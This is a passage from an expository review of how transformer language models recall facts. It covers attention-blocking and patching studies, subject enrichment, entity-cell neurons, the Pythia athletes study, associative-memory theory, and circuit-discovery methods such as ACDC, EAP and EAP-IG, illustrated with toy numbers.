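Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. The head computes a score for each position and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. Setting a position's score to minus infinity makes its weight 0, so the head can't read that position. The researchers did this for all heads in a window of neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The window covered nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 layers in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it answered correctly.

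Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the final position before the subject does. When the researchers left only one of the subject's tokens readable, the model usually still gave the same answer if that token was the last one. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' early site.

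Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking the first position in the prompt, which harms these models whichever word is there, and the subject comes first in "Beats Music is owned by". When attention to the first position was left intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. The method can also miss information that has already moved to another position in a layer below the window. The two peaks kept their order when the first position was left intact, so their order is better evidence than their exact sizes.

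In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested the order directly in four newer models. The experiment patches the residual stream at the final position from one prompt into another. Suppose the model is completing a prompt about the capital of France, and the patch comes from a prompt about the language of Japan. If the model answers "French", the patch carried the relation but not the country. If it answers "Japanese", the patch carried the other prompt's answer. In the middle layers, the best patches transferred the relation alone in 79% to 86% of cases and the complete answer in at most 11%. Transfer of the complete answer became more common than transfer of the relation alone only in later layers.

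The table shows the layer at which patches began to work reliably, meaning in more than 40% of cases at two tested layers in a row.

| Model | Layers | Relation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

With a threshold of 50%, the gaps shrink to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order stays the same. In early layers, patching the subject's own token changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the final token did so in about 2%. In late layers the two results swapped. The delay therefore doesn't mean that the model is slow to process the subject. Agarwal also included tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses, so the order is not specific to facts about the world.

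### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

To find out what information about a subject builds up inside the model, Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it was only 4.1% when they used the average of the subject's original embeddings instead. For Iron Man, the high-scoring tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

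They call this process subject enrichment, and it depends mainly on the early MLP layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Enrichment seems to bring in related words, including some that are wrong for the subject, so the model still has to select from them. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL favoured "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

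That selection happens largely in attention. Geva and colleagues examined what each layer's attention heads jointly added at the final position, and counted an extraction when the token scored highest by that output was the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP layers. The heads did more than copy the subject's strongest association, since at extraction the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the token ranking given by the subject's own state.

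Both earlier stages contribute to this step. When the researchers replaced the subject's enriched state with one from an early layer, extraction fell by up to half. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it to 31.5%. Extraction still occurred for nearly a third of the facts when the final position couldn't attend to the subject. Some information about the subject may have reached the relation's tokens first, or the relation alone may have been enough to make a common answer likely.

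The weights of the attention heads also seem to contain some of the associations. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the matrix W of at least one head mapped a token in the subject's name to ten top outputs that included the answer. One head, for example, maps "iPod" to "Apple". These mappings occurred in 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. If attention heads do store part of a fact, a search that covers only MLP neurons, as Dai and colleagues' did, will miss that part.

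### Weak contributions that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less tidy process than the chain suggested so far, in which the relation acts as a query and a head returns the one matching fact. They studied Pythia-2.8b on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", using 106 prompts across ten relations. A head's output is a sum over positions, so they could calculate separately how much each head raised the logit of "Italy" by reading the subject and by reading the relation.

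Subject heads attend almost only to the subject and promote things associated with it. Relation heads attend almost only to the relation and promote many possible answers, in this case countries. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position also promote many answers of the right type, without raising the correct one above the rest. Excluding a few components that lowered the correct answer's logit, subject heads supplied 18% of that logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%.

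The following example shows how such contributions can combine. It uses invented numbers, leaves out mixed heads, and limits the model to three possible words.

| Contribution to the logit | Apple | headphones | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The subject heads alone would make the model answer "headphones", and either of the other two contributions alone would make it answer "Google". No single contribution gives "Apple" a probability above 0.27, but together they give it 0.84 because "Apple" is the only word that all three promote.

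This arrangement can make the methods described earlier misleading. An attribution method would credit the MLP layers with promoting "Apple", because removing their contribution lowers its probability from 0.84 to 0.71, even though on their own they favour "Google". Comparing the logits of "Apple" and "Google" instead would hide most of the contribution that raises the logits of companies in general. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which explains why the model prefers Mary to John but not why it answers with a name at all.

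The main evidence that real models work like this is the wrong answers they rank just below the correct one. After "Italy", Pythia's next choices for the Colosseum prompt were "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which is connected to it but is not a country. Subject heads also promote facts that don't answer the prompt. A head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt is about which country he is from.

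Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits. They left the rest of the model's computation unchanged because other components often compensate for a missing one. For the prompts about countries, the average losses correspond to a probability of about 0.60 for the correct answer before the intervention. This fell to 0.21 without the direct contribution of the MLP layers, 0.17 without that of the subject heads, 0.09 without that of the mixed heads and 0.02 without that of the relation heads. How much each group mattered varied a lot between relations. Removing the relation heads' contribution raised the loss by 710% for countries but by only 11% for the main nutrient in a food.

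The division into groups also depends partly on definition. A head counts as a subject head if it gets more than ten times as much of its effect from the subject as from the relation, and the researchers admit that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, some relation heads did favour the correct answer. One promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. This preference disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from those tokens to the subject. Information about the subject had evidently moved to the relation's tokens first, which may also explain some of the extractions that Geva and colleagues saw with the subject blocked.

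### How distinct the stages are

Niu and colleagues repeated the causal tracing experiments. They argue that many individual facts do not show the separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, MLP layers have an effect at both sites. Averaging over many facts reproduces the separation, but a weaker MLP effect remains at the late site. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, later than the attention peak at around layer 25.

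This is a good objection to the two-site hypothesis, in which MLP layers recall the fact and attention only copies it, because an average map can look clear even if few individual facts follow it. The objection is weaker against later versions of the account. Geva and colleagues found that MLP layers sometimes extract the answer, and Chughtai and colleagues found that these layers supply almost a third of the correct logit at the final position, so we would expect an MLP effect at the late site.

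The roles of MLP and attention layers also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers are most important in GPT-style models, while attention is more important in models based on Qwen. Yet in the Qwen model that Agarwal tested, information about the relation still reached the final position before information about the subject. This order therefore seems to hold more generally than the link between each stage and one type of component. It need not mean that there is a single fixed route, since *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes alternative paths through the layers for the same fact.

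### Heads that carry the relation

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence of where a model represents the relation. Popovič and Färber had three Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fill in blanks in ordinary sentences. They recorded what every attention head added to the residual stream just before the model produced the object. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to distinguish five relations using five examples of each.

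The probe was right about 90% to 91% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A probe that used the attention layers' combined output was right only 75% to 87% of the time, so adding the heads' outputs together seems to obscure some of the signal. When the probe could use only what each head had read from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt, as the staged account predicts.

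The result does not mean that each relation has its own head. With 16 relations to choose from, the probe's average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was between 67% and 72%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". The probe was more precise for relations where it relied on fewer heads, while vaguer relations such as "part of" seem to leave a more diffuse signal. Popovič and Färber stress that these scores explain the probe's decisions. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

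In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found evidence that models do use such heads. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus". Replacing the relation had a much larger effect on which heads read the subject than replacing the year did. The heads most sensitive to the relation also contributed causally to the correct answer through what they read from the subject.

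Their results also show that enrichment can begin to select an answer when the context allows it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model processes the name before the relation, so its state at the name can't depend on which fact is needed. In the prompts about Ronaldo, the year comes first, and the state at his name already depends on it. Patching that state from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt raised the logit of the 2010 club, lowered that of the 2020 club and hardly affected his other clubs. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The final position also read the year directly, and the contributions of the two routes added up. Enrichment may also begin to select the answer in "The capital of Canada is", where "capital" comes before "Canada".

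### The missing neurons

None of these experiments shows which neurons enrich the subject. Geva and colleagues made a start by taking the 100 neurons that contributed most at the subject's last token in each of the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL. They then looked at which words each neuron's output vector promoted. For Beats Music, they found that neuron 5488 in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS".

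Besides "Apple", this neuron promotes "Technologies", "software" and "cloud", which suit many technology companies, so it does not seem specific to the fact that Apple owns Beats Music. A neuron for the English footballer Mark Walters promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "rebounds" and "touchdowns", which belong to other sports. These neurons seem to add a broad topic, and the specific fact may only emerge from the sum of many of them. The researchers picked the examples by hand, did not test what happens when these neurons are inactive, and left a systematic study to future work.

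The connections between neurons and heads are also missing. A neuron-level explanation would have to show which neurons respond to the name "Beats Music", which later neurons they activate, and which heads read the result. Agarwal's experiments establish when the subject's information starts to determine the output at the final position, but do not identify the heads that bring it there. Chughtai and colleagues found that MLP layers at the final position promote answers of the right type, but not which neurons do so or whether those neurons respond to the output of the relation heads.

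## Recognising the subject: entity cells and the athletes study

Two teams have searched for the neurons that turn a name into a known person or place, with different results. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons in the early layers that seem to stand for well-known entities such as Barack Obama. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how a model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport, and gave up on a neuron-level explanation after six or seven person-months. Both teams looked at the last token of the name, where subject enrichment takes place.

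### A neuron for Barack Obama

Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Yona and colleagues looked for the equivalent in language models. They call an MLP neuron an entity cell if it detects a given entity and adds a vector associated with it to the residual stream. To find these cells, they kept the entity the same and varied the attribute, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues had found their knowledge neurons by varying the wording of one fact.

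They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and standardised it, using the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. If z is the standardised activation, the neuron's stability score for an entity is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about that entity, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, and one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model is the candidate cell.

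The researchers ran this search for 200 entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Qwen family and one each from OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. Obama's top neuron was neuron 10941 in layer 2.

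Yona and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture forces entity cells into early layers, but the score probably favours those layers. In the first few layers, little information from other words has reached the name, so most neurons' activations there will change little from one prompt to the next. That keeps the standard deviation low whether or not a neuron has anything to do with the entity. The researchers also used only two prompts per entity, and two values can be close by chance. A neuron with z values of 2.00 and 2.01 would score about 800, while one with values of 10 and 12 would score 121. The case for entity cells therefore depends mainly on what happens when someone changes them.

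### Suppressing and injecting a cell

Yona and colleagues suppressed a cell by multiplying its activation by a number that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, Qwen2.5-7B's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale that uses unfamiliar names as its reference point. Its recall of facts about Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression in this kind of test substantially impaired recall of the matching entity without destabilising the model.

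Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is much stronger than removing the neuron, because it then subtracts three times the vector it normally adds. In the toy model from the first section, setting neuron B to zero lowers the logit of "Ottawa" from 10 to 8. Multiplying B by −3 lowers it to 2, the value on the prompt about France, so B would look indispensable although it contributes far less than N. The 131 cells clearly have a specific influence on recall, but the test doesn't show that recall would fail if they were removed.

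The researchers used a second intervention to test whether one cell is enough for the model to answer a question about an entity. They took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with X. They set the activity of the cell's layer at X to its average over many entities, and then set the Obama cell to a value based on its activity when the name is present. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

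By this standard, the model could answer 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities when given the real name. Injecting an entity's own cell recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. The average activity alone recovered 1.8%, as did injecting another entity's cell. Adding more neurons hardly helped, since one cell was enough for 41 of 79 entities and a larger set was enough for 42.

The gap between the right cell and the wrong one is the best evidence in the study. However, the 63.3% covers only entities that had already passed the suppression test and questions the model could already answer. The researchers also tried nine injection strengths and kept the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look too good. The highest strength set the cell 200 times as far from its average value as the entity's own value is.

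### Identity or spelling

If the cell represents Obama rather than a string of letters, it should respond to other ways of writing the name. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" shared a cell with the agency's full name, and Paris had the same cell in several scripts. After the extra training that turns the base model into a chat assistant, 190 of 200 entities kept the same cell.

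Some entities in the full list share a cell. Madrid has the same cell as the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy the same as Helen of Troy, and Japan the same as the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the last token, so these neurons may respond mainly to that word. But the last word doesn't always determine the cell, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

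Results in other model families were much weaker:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In these four other model families, the candidate cells were spread over more layers and tended to lie deeper. Different forms of a name led to the same cell only 30% to 50% of the time. In OLMo, the best of the four, suppressing a cell also harmed recall of the control entity. Even Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the main model, gave noisier results. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain this, and describe entity cells as reproducible but dependent on the model.

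The entities are also unusually famous, because the researchers started with countries, cities and widely known people, then added others in order of popularity. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, so if the model has learned about more entities than that, they can't each have their own neuron in those layers. A model might well have dedicated neurons for Obama and Paris but process a minor league baseball player's name in some other way.

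### From 1,500 athletes to three sports

In the athletes study, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues, then the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expected facts to be in superposition, spread over many neurons, and wanted an example. They gave Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names to find the sport.

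The team established the coarse structure fairly easily. Attention layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the surname's position, where the residual stream then holds roughly the sum of a vector for each name. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team removed the other early components, the remaining five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, still identified the sport with 86% accuracy. The team still had to explain how those neurons do this.

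In the simplest answer, one neuron detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and its output vector contains "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, draws recall this way to introduce the idea to philosophers, and states that the one-neuron version is a simplification. A neuron can certainly combine two names. The function

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

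where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, gives 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise.

The team's first hypothesis was a version of this with superposition. Each neuron would respond to many names and each name would activate many neurons, but every neuron would still combine the two names in one step and output all the known facts about the person. In the third post of the series, the Google DeepMind team describes three tests, and the hypothesis failed each of them:

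1. If every neuron works directly from the names, the five layers should not depend on one another. Blocking the paths between them reduced performance, especially the paths from layer 2.
2. The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and ablated the neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the years of his NBA draft and an Olympic Games.
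3. The neurons that pass the sport to the later heads should combine the names themselves. The team measured how much more a neuron responds to the pair of names than the separate names would predict.

For the third test, if E is a neuron's average activation, the measure is

Excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither name)

A neuron that adds up the evidence from each name has an excess of 0, and one that requires both names has a positive excess. In the median case, a neuron's own nonlinear function produced about 23% of its excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining.

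### Hashing a name before looking it up

The second hypothesis starts from a problem with adding names together. If f is a linear measurement of such a sum, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan are both basketball players. If a neuron responds whenever f exceeds some threshold, and it responds to both players, it must also respond to at least one of the invented names on the right. The model could avoid this by first scrambling each pair of names into a vector unrelated to the vectors for similar names, much as a hash function does. Later neurons could then use that vector to look up the sport.

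The MLP layers' outputs went about 60% to 70% of the way towards completely breaking the additive relationship, which fits the hypothesis. But a classifier's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. If the first layers only scrambled names, the classifier should find no trace of the sport there, and its accuracy should jump once the look-up begins. The MLP layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones from the start, which would not happen if the first layers only scrambled names. The team concluded that the strong form of the hypothesis is false, and that a weaker form, in which scrambling and look-up overlap, is very hard to test.

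One neuron did have a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 tends to be more active for baseball players, and separates them from other athletes with an AUC of 0.893. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to a fall in the probability of the correct answer from about 0.85 to 0.75. The neuron partly amplifies evidence for baseball produced by earlier layers. On other text, it also responded to "External" in "External Links", so it is not specific to baseball.

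### Whether look-up has an interpretable inside

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argues that this failure was predictable. They define a pure memorisation task as one where past examples don't help with new ones, except by showing which answers are common. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't tell you which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

Their argument depends on a distinction between two types of feature. A macrofeature, such as having the first name George, applies to many inputs. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, applies to one input or a few closely related ones. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input helps to predict the answer, because the model could otherwise use it to generalise. The intermediate states can therefore represent only macrofeatures that don't help, or mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might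 output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and some other number for everyone else. Such a neuron is a small look-up table, and adding up many of these tables gives a larger one. An ordinary circuit explanation needs meaningful intermediate steps, and this computation would have none.

Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. The networks were no easier to interpret, although the researchers had complete control over the data.

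The argument is convincing for the task as they define it, but facts in language models differ from that task in two ways. First, the facts are not completely arbitrary. The team found that the surname alone predicts the sport better than chance, and a name's cultural origin may help too. They call such cases memorisation with rules of thumb and compare them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but the model has to memorise "children". Their argument covers only the part of a task that rules of thumb cannot predict.

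Second, a model usually stores many facts about one person. It could save computation by recognising Michael Jordan once and using the result to retrieve his sport, team and birthplace. "This is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, but it is also an understandable intermediate step. The argument shows only that a network can do without such a step. Nanda and colleagues accept that one neuron per entity would be easy to interpret, and object only that it seems very inefficient. If an entity cell does what Yona and colleagues think, it is a step of this kind.

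### How weights could store facts

Theoretical work shows that it is possible to understand a memory without being able to interpret its neurons. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, begin with a single matrix. Let eₓ be a vector for subject x and u_f(x) a vector for its answer. Then

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

stores all the pairs at once. Multiplying W by the vector for Canada returns a mixture of every stored answer, weighted by how similar its subject's vector is to Canada's. If the only other fact is that France's capital is Paris, and the two countries' vectors have a similarity of 0.1, the result is u_Ottawa + 0.1 u_Paris. "Ottawa" is still the best match.

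If the subject vectors have d dimensions and are all at right angles to each other, the matrix can store at most d facts. Random vectors overlap slightly, but they let the matrix store close to d² facts with different answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is roughly one fact per parameter.

An MLP layer can do the same. In a simplified version of Nichani and colleagues' construction, each of m neurons detects a random direction wᵢ and has the output vector

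vᵢ = (1/m) Σₓ h(wᵢ · eₓ) u_f(x)

where h is a fixed polynomial. The sum runs over all the facts, so practically every neuron contributes a little to every answer. No neuron is the Ottawa neuron, yet we know exactly why the memory works.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, use a design at the other extreme, with three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. One neuron detects the subject together with any relation that links it to that answer, and outputs the answer. The other two recover the relation or the subject when either is missing. A researcher could read this network neuron by neuron, but 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers would require three million neurons. In the distributed design, the number of parameters grows roughly with the number of facts. A network can do the task with readable or unreadable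 neurons, but pressure to keep the network small favours unreadable ones.

The task also does not determine which component stores the facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store them in its attention weights or in its MLP layer. When they trained such models, they could make either component smaller and the other larger and still get close to 100% accuracy, as long as attention remained large enough to pick out the relevant words.

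Trained networks may not use these memory designs. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes MLPs built by formula, whose efficiency at storing facts is within a factor of 6 to 10 of that of MLPs trained in the usual way. Training evidently finds a better method, which we can't learn from the formula.

### Storing the answers in the subject's vector

The subject vectors so far have been random, so the weights must store all the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let the model learn the vectors as well. In their account, Canada's vector becomes a sum of components for its capital, its currency and so on, and the MLP layer selects the component needed to answer the question. They prove that, for N subjects and R relations, vectors with dimension proportional to R log N are enough.

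They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with learned vectors memorised every fact with 128 dimensions, while models with fixed random vectors needed at least 512. They then froze a trained model, invented a completely new set of facts, and calculated subject vectors that encoded the new answers. The frozen MLP layer retrieved many of these answers, so it can't have stored the old facts as fixed pairs of subject and answer.

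When the vectors were too small, 78% to 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as when a model gives Canada's currency when asked for its capital. Such answers would occur 0.37% of the time by chance.

In this design, the embeddings hold the arbitrary table, and the MLP layer performs an operation that a person can describe. This weakens the idea that a network that looks up facts must be opaque throughout. But the design works neatly because each subject is a single token with its own learned vector. "Michael Jordan" has no such vector, so the early layers have to build one from two names, and Nanda and colleagues could not explain how.

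Ravfogel and colleagues found results in real language models that fit this reading. They trained linear probes on five pretrained models to predict the answer from the state at the subject's last token. For facts about people, the probes' mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right token always comes first) rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were usually 50% to 80% of the way through the model. These results are correlational, and they tested the selection mechanism itself only in their small models.

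Nanda and colleagues had similarly proposed that researchers treat the early layers as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding" for a name, and study how later circuits use that embedding.

### Access to an entity

The two studies' findings are in some tension, though less than it first appears. If all of Pythia's facts about Michael Jordan depended on a single cell in layers 2 to 6, ablating that cell should have impaired recall of all nine facts together. The low correlations are evidence against such a cell, but they come from one athlete in one model, and Pythia is older and smaller than the models Yona and colleagues tested. Yona and colleagues also used a much stronger form of suppression, which might reveal cells that ordinary ablation would miss.

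Suppose Qwen2.5-7B does have an Obama cell, and the model can name his wife when a researcher activates the cell at X. The cell's output vector might already contain "Michelle", as in Beckmann's diagram, or it might only identify Obama, so that later MLP layers have to supply the facts about him. The experiment doesn't show which is true, because every later layer keeps running during the injection.

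An experiment like Meng and colleagues', which froze MLP outputs, could distinguish these possibilities. It would inject the cell while holding the later MLP outputs at X to their values without the injection. If the model still answered "Michelle", the cell's own vector would probably carry the fact. I think the second possibility is more likely, because subject enrichment continues over many layers and the MLP layers in the athletes study depended on one another. In that case, neuron 10941 gives the model access to its stored information about Obama, while other neurons, not yet identified, produce his wife's name.

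## "The official language of France": a circuit found by removing connections

The earlier studies each examined part of the route from a name to an answer, but Yao and colleagues tried to map all of it. They gave GPT-2 medium prompts such as "The official language of France is", removed the model's internal connections one at a time, and kept those that the answer "French" depended on. They call the remaining connections a knowledge circuit, and propose this account to replace the view that isolated neurons hold a fact.

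### Removing edges one at a time

The procedure, called ACDC, comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC automates the search that Wang and colleagues did largely by hand. People still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the nodes beforehand, and they still have to work out what each surviving node does. The search has five steps:

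1. Sort the nodes of the graph so that the output comes first and the input embeddings come last.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn. Remove an edge provisionally by ablating what the earlier node contributes to this node's input.
3. Run the model and measure how much worse the graph now performs.
4. If the loss is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
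5. Go on to the next node, and stop after the last one.

Removing an edge is more selective than ablating a node. If head H feeds neurons N and B, removing the edge from H to N leaves B's input unchanged.

For a fact with subject s, relation r and object o, Yao and colleagues scored an edge e by

S(e) = log P(o | s, r) − log P(o | s, r, with e removed)

and deleted it if S(e) was less than τ. They tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, an edge goes if removing it lowers the probability of the answer by less than about 1%. Finding the circuit for one type of knowledge in GPT-2 medium took one to two days on a data-centre GPU.

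In the toy model, with "Toronto" at a logit of 5 as the only competing token, removing the edge from N to the output lowers the log-probability of "Ottawa" by 1.31. Removing B's edge lowers it by 0.04. All three thresholds would keep both edges, but a threshold of 0.05 would delete B's. Because ACDC starts at the output, it would reach B after deleting that edge and could then delete the edge from H to B without lowering the log-probability further, since B would no longer lead anywhere.

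Small losses can add up because ACDC compares each removal with the current graph, not the full model. A hundred deletions that each lower the log-probability by 0.009 lower it by 0.9 in total, which leaves 41% of the original probability. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the result, as Conmy and colleagues found in one of their experiments. If either of two edges is enough on its own, the search deletes the one it tests first, and the other then appears necessary.

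"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already explained. For completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. However, the results depended heavily on the replacement values and on the measure of performance. On two tiny transformers with a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when the replacement values came from other prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when they were zeros.

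Yao and colleagues changed the original method in two ways that affect their results. One was to use zeros as replacement values, whereas Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a different prompt. Yao and colleagues' circuits must therefore also include whatever the model needs to process an ordinary English sentence.

They also measured only the probability of the correct answer, whereas Conmy and colleagues mainly compared the whole distribution over next words. If an edge lowers this probability, removing it raises the probability, so the edge gets a negative score and the search deletes it. The resulting circuit can therefore answer better than the full model.

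### Estimating the effect of an edge from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests, which becomes impractical in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe a shortcut called edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from node u to node v, it estimates the change in the loss L as

EAP(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

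where zᵤ is u's output on the prompt of interest and z′ᵤ is its output on a second prompt, such as one about another country. The formula multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the loss at the starting point, so it is exact only if the loss is a straight line in between. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the scores of all edges at once.

EAP's estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. But EAP recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did in two of three tasks, perhaps because choosing a circuit only requires a rough ranking of the edges. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to refine the rest.

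Like any score based on a single slope, EAP fails when a model is nearly certain of its answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined it with integrated gradients, the technique that Dai and colleagues used to score neurons. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts:

EAP-IG(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂(input of v)

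Here z and z′ are the input embeddings of the two prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. Five steps were enough in practice.

The toy model shows the difference. Let the loss be the negative log-probability of "Ottawa", and suppose H's output rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the input changes from France to Canada.

| Edge | True fall in log-probability | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to output | 1.31 | 0.04 | 1.72 |
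| B to output | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

EAP makes N look almost irrelevant. EAP-IG shows that N is important but greatly overestimates B, because the model is less certain on the blended prompts and B's contribution matters more there. Measuring the difference in logits would avoid both errors here, since contributions to the logits add up in this model.

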